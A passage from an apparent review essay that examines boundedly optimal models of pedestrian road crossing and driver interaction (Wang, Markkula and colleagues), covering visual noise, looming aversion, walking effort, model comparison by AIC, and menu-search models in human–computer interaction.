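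Speed is hard to estimate this way, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a pedestrian takes ten glimpses of a car in one second and fits a straight line through them. An error of 2.2 m in each glimpse makes the estimated speed wrong by about 2.5 m/s, and an error of 16 m makes it wrong by about 18 m/s, which is more than the speed of most cars in a town. The filter does better because it starts with an estimate of the speed. But Wang and colleagues centre the filter's starting guesses on the car's true position and speed, which no pedestrian knows. A filter that started from the typical speed of traffic would at first underestimate the speed of fast cars.

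The main evidence for the filter comes from Kwon, Tadin and Knill (2015), in *Unifying account of visual motion and position perception*. They showed people a patch with a texture drifting inside it. The patch stayed still, but people saw it as shifted in the direction of the drift, especially when its edges were blurred or it was far from the centre of gaze. In the same conditions, the texture seemed to move more slowly. A Kalman filter produces both illusions. When the patch's position is uncertain, the filter attributes some of the texture's motion to the patch, which shifts its estimate of the patch's position and lowers its estimate of the texture's speed.

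Kwon and colleagues fitted the filter to these judgements and then, without changing any setting, predicted what people would see when the patch moved straight down while its texture drifted sideways. The filter's estimate of sideways position should soon stop changing while its estimate of sideways speed stays above zero. As predicted, people kept seeing the patch move diagonally after its perceived sideways position had stopped shifting, about a quarter of a second in.

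This strongly supports the filter as an account of how people track small patches on a screen. The support is weaker for Wang's pedestrian, because Kwon's filter receives direct signals of motion as well as position, while Wang's filter estimates speed from positions alone. Wang's pedestrian may therefore judge speed less accurately than a real person with the same error in position.

The filter is also the best possible estimator only if the size of the noise does not depend on what is being estimated, but here it depends on the car's distance. *Effect of depth information on multiple-object tracking in three dimensions* accepts the filter as an approximation in a similar case, on the grounds that the difference is small. Another condition is that speeds follow a Gaussian distribution. *A dynamic scale-mixture model of motion in natural scenes* reports more extreme speeds among moving objects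 in nature than a Gaussian predicts. This has little effect on the predictions but a large effect on how uncertain the observer should be. Wang's policy takes that uncertainty as an input, so an error there could make the simulated pedestrian too bold or too cautious.

### Looking the other way

The button-press model assumes that pedestrians keep their eyes on the car, which is reasonable for people in an experiment with one car to watch. People on a real street look elsewhere too, so in the driver model the pedestrian also chooses where to look. Vision is sharpest at the centre of gaze and gets worse with the angle ε away from it. Wang and colleagues take the rate of this decline from anatomy, using Andrew Watson's 2014 formula for the density of the retinal cells that carry fine detail:

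density(ε)/density(0) = 0.973 (1 + ε/1.084)⁻² + 0.027 e^(−ε/7.633)

Here ε is in degrees. Acuity is the square root of this ratio, and the model divides the error in distance by the acuity. At 10 degrees from the centre of gaze, acuity is 0.13, so the error is nearly eight times as large as at the centre. For a pedestrian with an angular error of 0.01 radians and a car 20 m away, the error in distance is 2.2 m when the pedestrian looks straight at the car and 17 m when they look 10 degrees to one side.

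The modellers convert the error in the angle to metres and then enlarge it, so a car 60 m away gets an error of 127 m, more than twice its actual distance. Enlarging the error before converting it would have given 10 m. In this model, the pedestrian receives no penalty for turning their eyes, and the driver's vision is equally sharp in every direction.

### Hands, legs and brakes

Muscles are less precise when they exert more force. In 1998, Christopher Harris and Daniel Wolpert proposed that the standard deviation of the noise in a movement command grows in proportion to the size of the command. This gives a reason to move slowly when accuracy matters. To cover the same distance in half the time, a hand needs four times the force, which makes the noise four times as large. The noise has less time to push the hand off course, but for a simple mass the landing points still scatter about 40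 per cent more widely. Models of reaching depend on this kind of noise. The simulated pedestrians in Wang's model have no such noise and always reach exactly the walking speed they chose.

Wang's pedestrians do respond late. The delay in the button-press model averages 0.6 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers 8.3 m during the average delay, so a good policy must allow for it. Wang and colleagues also tried fitting a separate delay for each participant, but the log-likelihood was slightly worse, at −536 compared with −533 for the model with a fixed delay. An extra adjustable number should never make the best fit worse, so this is probably another effect of imperfect training or chance.

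The delay applies only to action, so the pedestrian sees the car's position without lag. A Kalman filter can handle late measurements as well as noisy ones, and *Extrinsic and intrinsic dynamics in movement intermittency* uses one this way to study why people's movements come in bursts.

In the walking model and the driver model, the pedestrian keeps the same acceleration throughout each step, which researchers call ballistic control. The idea goes back to the 1940s, when Arnold Tustin and Kenneth Craik argued that people correct their movements at intervals, not continuously. Some later experiments suggest that walkers can adjust a step halfway through, but Wang and colleagues say they leave this out for simplicity.

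Step length depends on walking speed, s = v^0.42, so a step should last s/v = v^−0.58. At 1.4 m/s that is 0.82 seconds, while a real step takes a little over half a second. The paper on the driver model prints the exponent as +0.58, which would make steps last longer as a person walks faster, with a step taking 1.2 seconds at 1.4 m/s. If the simulation used the printed exponent, a simulated brisk walker would be committed to each decision for more than twice as long as a real one.

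Changing speed also takes energy. Wang and colleagues use a model of walking by Carlisle and Kuo in which the body swings over a stiff leg like an upside-down pendulum. When the front foot lands, the body has to turn from the downward end of one arc to the upward start of the next. With an angle φ between the legs, only v⁻ cos φ of the old speed v⁻ carries over, and a push from the back leg supplies the rest. The energy of the push, per kilogram of body weight, is

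u = (v⁻ cos φ − v⁺)² / (2 sin² φ)

where v⁺ is the new speed. With 40 degrees between the legs, keeping up a speed of 1.4 m/s takes 0.13 joules per kilogram at each step. Accelerating from 1.4 to 1.8 m/s in one step takes 0.64, about five times as much. Slowing to 1.07 m/s takes nothing, because the pedestrian can simply leave out the push. The model multiplies *u* by a weight *w* and subtracts the result from the reward.

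The driver has a different kind of limit. At each time step the driver chooses a target acceleration, and the car's actual acceleration moves part of the way towards it:

aₜ = aₜ₋₁ + (a_target − aₜ₋₁)/w_veh

If w_veh is 5 and the driver decides to brake at 3 m/s², the car brakes at 0.6 m/s² after one step, 2.0 after five and 2.7 after ten. Wang and colleagues say that this lag covers the slowness of both the driver's muscles and the vehicle, so a value fitted to one car might not suit the same driver in another. A fifth of the response comes in the first step, so the lag isn't a true reaction delay.

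### Is it a limit or a preference?

Noisy vision and ballistic steps restrict what a pedestrian can do. Other terms in these models lower the reward for things that the pedestrian can do perfectly well. The clearest case is the dislike of looming, the growth of an approaching object's image in the eye. For a car of width W, the image has an angular size of about W/d and grows at a rate of Wv/d². Dividing the rate by the size gives

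1/τ = v/d

which is one divided by the time to arrival. The model subtracts c/τ from the reward for crossing, where *c* is the strength of the person's dislike. With c = 20 and a car 4 seconds away, this costs 5 of the 20 points for crossing safely. Wang and colleagues allowed *c* to go as high as 100, but they also cut off rewards below −20. A pedestrian with c = 100 therefore gets the same −20 for a safe crossing in front of a car 2.3 seconds away as for being hit by it.

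Dividing by the size of the image also means that cars the same number of seconds away are treated alike, whatever their speed. Suppose two cars are both 4.6 seconds away, but one is travelling twice as fast and is therefore twice as far off. The faster car's image grows half as quickly, so a pedestrian who disliked the growth itself would mind that car less. But 1/τ is the same for both cars, so any effect of speed has to come from another part of the model.

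The papers do not separate limits from preferences consistently. The paper on the walking model counts looming aversion as a sensory constraint, and the paper on the driver model counts walking effort as a motor constraint, although both affect only the reward. In the driver model, the pedestrian changes speed gradually in part because effort reduces the reward, while the driver does so only because the car responds gradually. *Explaining human interactions on the road* (Markkula, Lin and colleagues, 2023) penalises speed and acceleration for both road users and describes these penalties as discomfort or effort.

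An experimenter can tell a limit from a preference by changing the incentives. Suppose pedestrians are paid for correctly judging how far away a car is. Someone with blurred vision still gets it wrong, however large the payment. Someone who sees well but strongly dislikes looming cars gives the right answer and stays on the kerb. If the experimenter then pays enough for crossing, the second person crosses safely, while the first either keeps waiting or crosses at the risk of having misjudged the distance.

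A model explains people's caution around cars if the caution results from blurred vision and a wish not to be hit. If the modeller instead writes in a dislike of close cars, the model explains the caution no better than a hand-written rule would. The two accounts also lead to different advice, because better street lighting helps people who cannot see well but not people who see the car clearly and dislike being near it. A machine that infers what people want will also get it wrong if it treats the effects of their limits as preferences.

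Looming aversion could itself result from a sensory limit. People who often misjudge distances may have learned to keep clear of anything that grows quickly in their view. Wang and colleagues suggest that the use of looming may be part of a boundedly optimal strategy. If so, the aversion should emerge from the optimisation, and a modeller who also writes it into the reward counts the same caution twice.

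Effort depends on the energy *u*, which follows from mechanics and is the same for anyone with the same gait, and on the weight *w*, which measures how much a person minds spending that energy. The fastest speed the legs can reach is a real limit, which the models set through the range of speeds available.

### A general price on thinking

Another group of researchers avoids describing eyes and legs one by one, and charges for the processing of information in general. Schach, Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory*, start from a default behaviour p₀, which gives the probability of each action before the person has considered the situation. Thinking moves behaviour away from this default, at a cost. The best behaviour *p* maximises

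E[U] − (1/β) D(p‖p₀), where D(p‖p₀) = Σ p(a) ln( p(a)/p₀(a) )

E[U] is the expected utility. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far behaviour has moved from the default, and 1/β is the price per unit of D. The solution is

p(a) ∝ p₀(a) e^(βU(a))

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 20 per cent of the time by default, and going is now worth 12 points and waiting 10. The pedestrian goes 23 per cent of the time with β = 0.1, 65 per cent with β = 1, and almost always with β = 5. The pedestrian's choices approach the default as β approaches zero and become perfectly rational as β grows without limit.

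The question of whether people have a limit or a preference also arises here. Schach and colleagues derive a penalty on information processing from a cap on its amount. In any one task, a suitable penalty gives the same behaviour as a given cap, but the two differ when the task changes. If all the rewards double, a person with a fixed cap behaves as before, whereas a person with a fixed penalty per bit processes more information. In their experiment, ten people had to point very quickly at one of four overlapping targets. When one target became much more likely than the others, people processed less information (with the longer time to react, 1.09 bits instead of 1.56) and hit the targets about as often. This rules out a fixed number of bits but is compatible with a fixed penalty.

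Some models already include such a penalty implicitly. If the default is to choose every action equally often, D is a constant minus the entropy of the behaviour, and the formula becomes reward plus a bonus for randomness. Soft actor–critic, the algorithm used in Wang's driver model, maximises this sum. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) points out the connection between limited information and this family of algorithms. The pedestrian and driver therefore have a general limit in addition to the specific ones, and a setting of the training method determines its strength.

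A general penalty on information needs few assumptions, applies to any task with a stated utility, and gives an upper bound on how well anybody could do with a certain amount of information. It can also produce behaviour that simple randomness does not. In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load*, Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2023) simulated a choice between three options of uncertain value. When the penalty was small, the agent varied its choices to allow for the chance that each option was the best. When the penalty was moderate, it always chose the option with the highest average value, since always making the same choice requires no information. It chose at random only when the penalty was large.

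A general penalty on information treats every bit alike. The modeller has to add the fact that a car at 60 m is harder to judge than one at 20 m, and specify what changes at night. The modeller also has to choose the default. Where noise enters the model can also affect behaviour. When Markkula and colleagues added noise to the pedestrian's estimate of how good each action was, walking speed varied without a pattern. When they added noise to what the pedestrian saw, the pedestrian hesitated, because the harm from a car arriving earlier than expected far outweighs the benefit of one arriving later.

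Schach and colleagues combined the two approaches in a model that applied a general penalty for planning a movement and included each person's own motor noise. Without that noise, one bit would be enough to hit every time, because the targets overlapped in pairs and a perfectly steady hand could aim at one of two overlaps. With average noise, the best possible performance took about 1.7 bits, and people's results were much closer to the prediction that included noise.

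### What is measured and what is fitted

| Part of the model | Set beforehand | Fitted to behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Error in judged distance | Eye height: 1.6 m for pedestrians, 1.2 m for drivers | Size of the angular noise |
| Vision away from the centre of gaze | Density of retinal cells | Nothing |
| Reaction delay | 0.6 s, standard deviation 0.2 s | Nothing in the main version |
| Walking steps | Relation of step length to speed | Nothing |
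| Walking effort | Pendulum formula | Weight *w* |
| Driver's acceleration | Form of the equation | Smoothing factor w_veh |
| Looming aversion | The formula 1/τ | Strength *c* |

In Wang's models, the form of each limit comes mostly from earlier research, and its size comes from the behaviour that the model is meant to explain. The eye heights in the middle column are round numbers applied to everyone, not measurements.

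Fitted parameters may not measure what they are named after. Wang and colleagues estimated each participant's visual noise in the walking model separately for day and night. They expected that people crossed more often by day because they saw better, but found no clear relation between the fitted noise and how often people crossed. The fitted noise may also reflect some effect of looming or effort.

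Motor and visual noise can be measured separately from the task being modelled. Schach and colleagues had each person point at a single known target 100 times in a row, with plenty of time, at each of the four positions. Because there was nothing to decide, the scatter in their pointing was motor noise, and the researchers used it unchanged in the main analysis. For vision, *A comparative analysis of perceptual noise in lateral and depth motion* uses eye movements to estimate how uncertain people are about the speed of objects moving sideways or in depth. An experimenter could measure pedestrians' vision in a similar way before they cross, and use the result in the model instead of the fitted σᵥ.

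## Does the model predict how people cross a road?

Yueyang Wang, Gustav Markkula and their colleagues compared each of their three models with real people's behaviour. They tested the button-press model on 20 people in virtual-reality headsets, the walking model on people who walked through simulated traffic, and the driver model on pedestrians and drivers at a zebra crossing in Leeds. They also tested versions of the models with one or more assumptions removed, to see what each assumption contributes.

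### Four habits of pedestrians

The button-press data come from an experiment that Oscar Giles and colleagues reported in 2019. Participants aged 24 to 60 stood at a virtual zebra crossing on a road 5.85 m wide. Each went through 14 scenarios once, which gave 280 trials. The car started at 25 or 50 km/h, with a time to arrival of 2.3, 4.6 or 6.9 seconds. It kept its speed in six scenarios, and in the other eight it braked from the start and stopped 4 or 8 m short of the participant. It never reacted to the participant's actions.

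Wang and colleagues wanted a model that reproduces four habits known from earlier research:

- People are more likely to cross in front of a car when its time to arrival is longer.
- At the same time to arrival, they are more likely to cross in front of a faster car.
- When a nearby car is braking for them, they set off sooner if it was going slowly to begin with.
- They also set off sooner if the braking car stops further away.

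In this sample, time to arrival strongly affected gap acceptance, the decision to cross in front of the car. The effect of speed on gap acceptance just missed statistical significance at p < 0.05. In their preprint, Wang and colleagues report p-values of 0.057 for cars 4.6 seconds away and 0.077 for cars 6.9 seconds away. The small sample is the likely reason, because speed clearly affected when people pressed the button for cars 4.6 seconds away, and other researchers have found that speed affects gap acceptance in several age groups.

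People may show the two habits with braking cars simply because they wait until the car has almost stopped, without being sensitive to speed or stopping distance as such. A car that brakes evenly comes to rest after 2(τ − s/v) seconds, where τ is the time to arrival at the start, *v* the starting speed and *s* the distance at which it stops. With τ = 2.3 s and a stop 4 m away, the slow car comes to rest after 3.4 seconds and the fast one after 4.0. If the fast car stops 8 m away, it also comes to rest after 3.4 seconds.

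### Earlier models of the same decision

Many earlier models of crossing are logit models, which turn a weighted sum of traffic measurements into a probability:

P(cross) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bτ + cv))

The researcher picks the weights *a*, *b* and *c* that best fit people's choices. In 2014 Tibor Petzoldt used a model of this type to describe the effect of speed. In 2022 Kai Tian and colleagues got a better fit by using looming instead of measurements of the gap. *Deconstructing Pedestrian Crossing Decision-making in Interactions with Continuous Traffic* criticises many crossing models for relying on external quantities such as time to collision and largely ignoring what pedestrians can see.

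Evidence-accumulation models also predict when people set off. The simulated pedestrian adds up noisy evidence that crossing is safe and goes once the total reaches a threshold. Jami Pekkanen and colleagues applied such a model to the same virtual-reality experiment. According to Wang and colleagues, it reproduces three of the four habits, all except the earlier start before slow braking cars. Its quantitative fit was limited, however, and it used one set of parameters for everybody.

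In all these models the researcher writes the decision rule. A positive weight *c* on speed describes the preference for crossing in front of fast cars, but does not explain why anyone would have it. Wang's pedestrian has no such weight. If the preference appears after training, it must come from the limits, the reward or the training.

### What each assumption contributes

Wang and colleagues trained four variants of the model: one with noisy vision, one with looming aversion, one with both, and one with neither. They compared the variants by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is 2k − 2 ln L, where *k* is the number of fitted parameters and L is the likelihood of the human data under the model. A lower AIC is better, and an extra parameter lowers it only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1. The last column in the table is the average difference between the predicted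 and observed mean crossing times across the scenarios.

| Model variant | Fitted parameters | Log-likelihood | AIC | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither assumption | 0 | −1289 | 2578 | 2.90 s |
| Looming aversion only | 20 | −594 | 1227 | 0.94 s |
| Noisy vision only | 20 | −588 | 1215 | 1.30 s |
| Both, fitted to each person | 40 | −533 | 1146 | 0.34 s |
| Both, one shared set of values | 2 | −547 | 1098 | 0.36 s |

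Without either assumption, the simulated pedestrian crosses at once in every scenario, even when the car is 2.3 seconds away. At the experiment's walking speed, a person could just get across in time, but people almost never tried. This variant assigns almost no probability to hesitation, so nearly any model of a hesitant pedestrian would beat its AIC of 2578. The drop in AIC from 1215 to 1146 is better evidence, because it compares the full model with one whose pedestrian already hesitates.

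With looming aversion alone, the model reproduces the effects of time to arrival and stopping distance. It cannot produce a preference for crossing in front of faster cars when cars keep a constant speed, because the penalty depends only on time to arrival. With noisy vision alone, the model produces that preference for cars 4.6 seconds away, but not the effect of stopping distance. Only the full model reproduces all four habits. It also reproduces a reversal when a braking car starts 4.6 seconds away, with people more willing to cross in front of the fast car early on and the slow car later.

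The model's fit also depends on the form of the aversion. When Wang and colleagues replaced looming aversion with a penalty for letting the car come too close, the AIC rose to 1208 and the mean error to 0.99 seconds.

The model with a single noise value and a single looming weight for everybody has the best AIC in the table. Fitting each person separately adds 38 parameters but raises the log-likelihood by only 14, so these data give little reason to think that the fitted differences between people are real. In *Modeling human road crossing decisions as reward maximization with visual perception limitations*, Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023) found the opposite with an earlier version of the model, which had noisy vision but no looming aversion and used only the 120 trials with constant-speed cars. Individual noise values gave that version a better AIC than a shared value did (57 against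 113). Some of the apparent difference in eyesight may have come from something the simpler model left out.

In the full model, pedestrians with more visual noise crossed slightly sooner on average, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that poor vision makes people careful. Wang and colleagues suggest that a pedestrian who sees well can predict how a braking car's looming will decrease and wait for that, while one who sees badly gains less by waiting, but they do not claim to understand the relation fully.

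### Is the preference for faster cars a bias?

When two cars will arrive at the same moment, people tend to cross in front of the faster one, which is farther away. Petzoldt attributed this preference to a bias in how people estimate time to arrival, with too much weight on distance. Tian and colleagues explained it by the faster car's image growing more slowly as it approaches. Wang and colleagues argue that the preference may be a sound response to noisy vision, because a simulated pedestrian with noisy vision developed it in training. The simulated pedestrian was rewarded for crossing quickly and safely and had no built-in preference for distant cars.

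Their best explanation is that the pedestrian's estimates of arrival time vary more widely for the slower car. Suppose two cars are both 4.6 seconds away, one 31.8 m off at 25 km/h and the other 63.6 m off at 50 km/h. The pedestrian needs 3 seconds to get clear and judges each car's speed with a standard deviation of 3.5 m/s. To arrive within 3 seconds, the slow car would have to be going 3.7 m/s faster than it seems, which has a probability of about 15 per cent. The fast car would have to be going 7.3 m/s faster than it seems, which has a probability of about 2 per cent. A pedestrian who treated the two alike would either take too large a risk with the slow car or wait unnecessarily for the fast one.

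The example depends heavily on using the same uncertainty in speed, 3.5 m/s, for both cars. Wang's model does roughly this, since its Kalman filter starts with one standard deviation for all cars, taken from the spread of speeds in the experiment. If people's errors were proportional to speed, say a quarter of it, the risk would be about 2 per cent for both cars and there would be no reason to prefer the fast one. Errors in judging distance favour the slow car. An angular error of 0.01 radians in a single glance shifts the estimated position of the slow car by 5 m, or 0.8 seconds of travel, and that of the fast car by 18 m, or 1.3 seconds.

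So blurred vision may not be enough to justify the preference. How accurately people judge high and low speeds also matters, and an experimenter could measure this directly. Retraining the model with proportional errors would show how much of the effect comes from the filter's starting values. Wang and colleagues write that they "have not been able to fully explain why" the behaviour is boundedly optimal.

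Biased estimates can also be adaptive. A pedestrian who cannot yet tell how fast a car is going might assume the average of the two speeds, 10.4 m/s. The slow car would then seem to be 3.1 seconds away and the fast one 6.1. These estimates are biased in the way Petzoldt described, but assuming a typical speed is sensible for someone with little information. Researchers could separate this account from Wang's by asking people to estimate arrival times as well as to cross. Estimates for slow cars would be more scattered under Wang's explanation and too short on average under this one.

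The 2023 version of the model showed the preference at the wrong time gaps. The simulated pedestrian favoured fast cars that were 2.3 seconds away, where people hardly ever crossed, and showed no preference at 6.9 seconds, where people tended to have one. Wang and colleagues think this is because the model accepted gaps somewhat too readily. By 6.9 seconds it was already crossing every time, so speed could make no difference.

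### Walking through a gap between two cars

In the experiment behind the walking model, people crossed on foot between two virtual cars travelling at 25 or 30 mph, 3 or 5 seconds apart. The second car either kept its speed or braked. Some braking cars switched on a cyan light around the windscreen, which participants knew meant the car was yielding. The scene was set in daytime or at night, and the participants included younger and older adults.

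Here speed clearly affected gap acceptance (p < 0.001). In the statistical analysis by Wang and colleagues, an extra 5 mph increased people's willingness to cross about as much as an extra 0.6 seconds of gap. The smaller experiment had left doubt about whether people behave this way, and this result removes most of it.

Wang and colleagues found 19 statistically significant effects in the human data and checked which ones appeared in each of three variants of the model. One variant has only the sensory assumptions (noisy vision and looming aversion), another has only the motor assumptions (walking effort and a fixed acceleration during each step), and the full model has both.

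| Behaviour | Effects in people | Full model | Sensory only | Motor only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing in front of a car that keeps its speed | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Crossing early in front of a car that yields | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Time of setting off | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Walking speed | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 19 | 13 | 4 | 5 |

The model does best on walking speed. People walked about 0.09 m/s more slowly through a 5-second gap than through a 3-second one, and about 0.19 m/s faster when they crossed early than when they waited for the car to slow down. Both patterns follow from a trade-off between time and effort. If hurrying takes no extra effort, a pedestrian has no reason to slow down in a long gap, so the variant without motor assumptions missed every effect on walking speed. Its simulated pedestrian also changed speed abruptly from moment to moment. With the motor assumptions, the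 pedestrian sped up and slowed down smoothly, as people do.

The table also weakens noisy vision as an explanation for the preference for faster cars. Noisy vision was enough to produce the preference in the button-press study. In the walking study, only the full model showed it, and the variant with noisy vision and looming aversion did not. This is probably because a pedestrian in that variant can switch to any speed up to 2 m/s at every moment, so it can escape from a bad decision and has less need to be careful beforehand. The two car speeds were also closer together than in the first experiment. Either way, noisy vision produces the preference only under other conditions, such as when the pedestrian cannot change speed at will.

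All six effects that the full model misses concern when people set off. Three are differences between day and night. The others are the effect of the gap on people who crossed early in front of a yielding car, the effect of speed on people who crossed late, and the effect of the signalling light. The sensory variant reproduced the gap effect and the motor variant reproduced the speed effect, so combining the assumptions lost two effects that the simpler variants had captured. Wang and colleagues point out that the missed effects were small, except for the effect of the gap on early crossers. They suggest that their dividing line between early and late crossings, drawn from the human data, may not suit the model.

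The model did not reproduce the light's effect on when people set off, which is more troubling for a theory of optimal behaviour. When the light was on, people who crossed late set off 0.58 seconds sooner. The policy received the state of the light as an input, and only yielding cars used the light in the experiment. If the training followed the same rule, the best policy would rely entirely on the light and set off even sooner than people did. The failure therefore looks more like incomplete training than a human limit. The model did reproduce the light's effect on walking speed, but that effect was only 0.013 m/s.

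Two of the 13 successes are differences between day and night. In the dark, people crossed less often in front of cars that kept their speed, and less often crossed early in front of cars that yielded. Wang and colleagues fitted the model's noise values separately for day and night, using data that included these crossing rates. The fitted noise had no clear relation to how often people crossed, so the model matches the difference but does not explain it as an effect of poorer vision.

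Younger and older participants also behaved differently, and in preliminary tests the model could not easily reproduce the difference. Wang and colleagues suspect that they have not found the sensory or motor mechanism that matters most to the effect of age. A theory based on sensory and motor limits should be useful here, because experimenters can measure how those limits change with age.

The paper is inconsistent about start times. In one passage, people set off earlier in front of faster cars and in longer gaps, but the regression results show the reverse. When the car kept its speed, people who took the gap set off about 0.2 seconds later at 30 mph than at 25 mph, and about 0.2 seconds later in a 5-second gap than in a 3-second one. The model's start times shift in the same direction.

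### A pedestrian and a driver who adapt to each other

Real drivers respond to pedestrians, so Wang and colleagues trained a simulated pedestrian and a simulated driver together. Each policy received its own agent's parameters, such as visual noise, but only the average and spread of the other agent's parameters. This represents a pedestrian who knows roughly how drivers see and brake, but not how this particular driver does.

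The human data came from recordings of a zebra crossing in Leeds. From 311 pedestrians walking east and 49,167 vehicles heading north, Wang and colleagues kept only the 34 encounters in which one pedestrian and one vehicle were in the area together for at least 6 seconds with nobody else involved. Each pedestrian appeared only once, so the researchers could not fit the model to individuals. Instead, they estimated the average and spread of four parameters across the population, eight numbers in all.

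They compared the full model with three reduced variants and with behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to copy recorded human actions without a reward or stated limits. Every simulation started from the real positions and speeds. Displacement is the distance between the simulated and real positions, averaged over the encounter or taken at its end. The negative log-likelihood measures how unusual the simulated behaviour would be among real road users, averaged over features such as speed, acceleration and the distance between the two road users. Lower values are better in every column.

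| Model | Negative log-likelihood | Average displacement | Final displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.92 | 5.92 m | 11.54 m |
| No limits | 3.57 | 5.17 m | 11.79 m |
| Visual limits only | 3.28 | 4.60 m | 11.36 m |
| Motor limits only | 3.19 | 5.61 m | 9.41 m |
| Visual and motor limits | 2.42 | 2.87 m | 5.41 m |

The full model's average displacement is 44 per cent lower than that of the model with no limits. The error is still large, since somebody walking at 1.4 m/s covers only 8.4 m in 6 seconds. Neither sensory nor motor limits help much alone, and motor limits alone make the average displacement worse. The simulated encounters suggest why. Without motor limits, the pedestrian hurried across first every time and the driver barely slowed down, so poor vision made little difference. With motor limits but perfect vision, the driver braked early and hard. When the driver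 was also uncertain of the pedestrian's position, it braked more gently, more like real drivers.

Some of the gain attributed to motor limits comes from a preference for less walking effort. The variants without motor limits also lack the penalty for walking effort, so nothing stops their pedestrians from walking as fast as the simulation allows. Their worst scores by far are for pedestrian speed, with a negative log-likelihood of 7.9. The comparison shows that simulated pedestrians need some reason not to rush, and real people may have several besides saving energy. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that each variant removes several mechanisms at once, which makes it impossible to attribute the gain to any single one.

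In the full model the pedestrian also learned where to look, although the reward had no term for gaze. It tended to look right, towards the oncoming car. In two encounters where the car mattered, the pedestrian looked right early, and in another, where the car was no threat, it mostly looked ahead. In the variant with visual limits alone, gaze stayed more central, presumably because that pedestrian always crossed before the car and so had little need to watch the traffic.

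Under bounded optimality, we would expect this from someone who sees sharply only at the centre of their gaze, and the modellers did not program it into the model. But Wang and colleagues did not compare it with where the real pedestrians looked, so for now it is a plausible prediction. Recordings of head movements at the same crossing would test it.

The full model fails most clearly in encounters where the real car went first. It usually predicted that the pedestrian would cross first. When it did predict that the car would go first, the simulated driver was more aggressive than the real one. Behavioural cloning generally did well in these encounters but failed in others, including one where its simulated driver stopped only after passing the crossing.

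The driver's reward may explain both halves of this failure. Passing the crossing earns 40 points minus half a point per second, and failing to yield incurs a 30-point penalty. Ignoring the discount, breaking the rule would be worthwhile only if yielding meant waiting more than 60 seconds, so a driver who finds a pedestrian at the kerb will almost always stop. The penalty applies only if the pedestrian is already near the kerb when the car reaches the crossing area, so a driver can avoid it by speeding up and getting there first. Real drivers sometimes fail to yield even when they are not in a great hurry, which this reward makes unlikely in the model.

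The likelihood score partly hides the problem because it measures how typical the simulated behaviour is of real behaviour, not how much of the range of real behaviour the simulation covers. A model can therefore score well while leaving out something that happens only occasionally, such as a car going first. The displacement figures penalise this kind of error more, because they compare each simulated encounter with the real one it is meant to reproduce. Wang and colleagues also report a statistic that compares whole distributions, and the full model had the best value for that too on the four main features.

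### How demanding are the tests?

The researchers set much of the reward by hand in all three studies. They chose the ±20 points in the button-press model, and they chose the 40 points for arriving in the driver model so that the variant without limits would cross reasonably. They made both choices before the main fitting. This makes the comparison between variants somewhat fairer, because no variant had a reward designed to make its own results look human. The walking model has fewer hand-set values because it fits each participant's time pressure, dislike of effort and dislike of looming, but this flexibility makes its successes less surprising. When Wang and colleagues tried to fit the time penalty in the driver model as well, training became slower and less stable, so they went back to a fixed value.

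Wang and colleagues mostly judged the models on the same data they had used to fit them. This hardly matters for the button-press model with shared parameters, because two parameters are too few to overfit 280 trials. It matters more for the walking model, because they fitted its five parameters per participant by matching four measures of behaviour, and the 19 listed effects concern those same four measures.

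Wang and colleagues also checked the driver model by fitting every model to two-thirds of the data and testing it on the remaining third. They repeated this three times, and the ranking stayed the same. However, they divided the data into 2-second segments, so parts of one encounter could appear in both the fitting and the test data. Keeping each encounter entirely in one set would have been a stricter test.

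Wang and colleagues compared the button-press model only with variants of itself, which were weak rivals. Pekkanen's evidence-accumulation model already existed for the same experiment, and a logit model would have been easy to fit to the choices. Bounded optimality may explain more than the older models, but we don't know whether it predicts the behaviour of these 20 people better.

The driver study does compare its model with a different kind, a cloning network, but cloning needs many examples, and this network had several thousand weights and only 34 encounters to learn from. A small early error also takes it into situations that no recording covers, where it makes larger errors. The network did worse, which shows that stated limits and rewards can make up for a lack of data, but this is little evidence about models trained on large traffic recordings. There is no comparison with an even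 simpler forecast, in which the pedestrian and the car keep their starting speeds.

The existing data would allow a more demanding test. Researchers could fit the button-press model to the six scenarios with constant-speed cars and then, without adjusting it, predict what the same people did when the car braked. If the fitted noise and dislike of looming describe the person, the same values should hold when the car brakes. There is no obvious way to make that prediction with a logit model fitted to constant-speed cars, so success would be strong evidence for bounded optimality.

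Nobody outside the group seems to have replicated the three studies. Wang's 2026 doctoral thesis collects four papers and manuscripts from the project and adds the check on rewards described earlier, but it comes from the same laboratory. The data and code for the button-press study are public, so other researchers could retrain that model and test the prediction for braking cars.

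## Does it predict typing, searching a screen and driving while distracted?

Somebody typing on a phone has to watch both the keyboard and the text, and a driver reading a map display has to look away from the road. The main limit in such tasks is that the eyes can point at only one thing at a time, whereas a pedestrian with one car to watch can keep looking at it. Researchers in human–computer interaction have built boundedly optimal models of several such tasks. Some of their tests are more demanding than those of the pedestrian models because they include conditions the models were not fitted to, such as a new keyboard layout.

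### Finding an item in a menu

Chen, Bailly and colleagues (2015), in *The Emergence of Interactive Behaviour*, modelled a person searching an unfamiliar drop-down menu for a command. At each step the simulated user can look at any item, select the one they are looking at, or leave the menu because the target seems to be missing. They can judge an item's meaning only by looking straight at it. They notice the length of the words just above and below with probability 0.89, and learn nothing about items further away. Each look takes 400 milliseconds, plus 37 + 2.7A milliseconds to move the eyes through an angle of A degrees. The reward is 10,000 points for selecting the right item and −10,000 for the wrong one, less one point per millisecond.

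The items are about 0.7 degrees apart, so moving the eyes to the next one takes 39 milliseconds and jumping four places down takes 45. The time a search takes therefore depends almost entirely on the number of looks. If a menu has two groups of four related items and the top item has nothing to do with the target, jumping straight to the fifth item saves three looks, or about 1.3 seconds. The rewards for a right and a wrong selection differ by 20,000 points, the equivalent of 20 seconds, so another look is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of an error by more than about 2.2 percentage points. The trained model was right 99 per cent of the time, about as often as people were.

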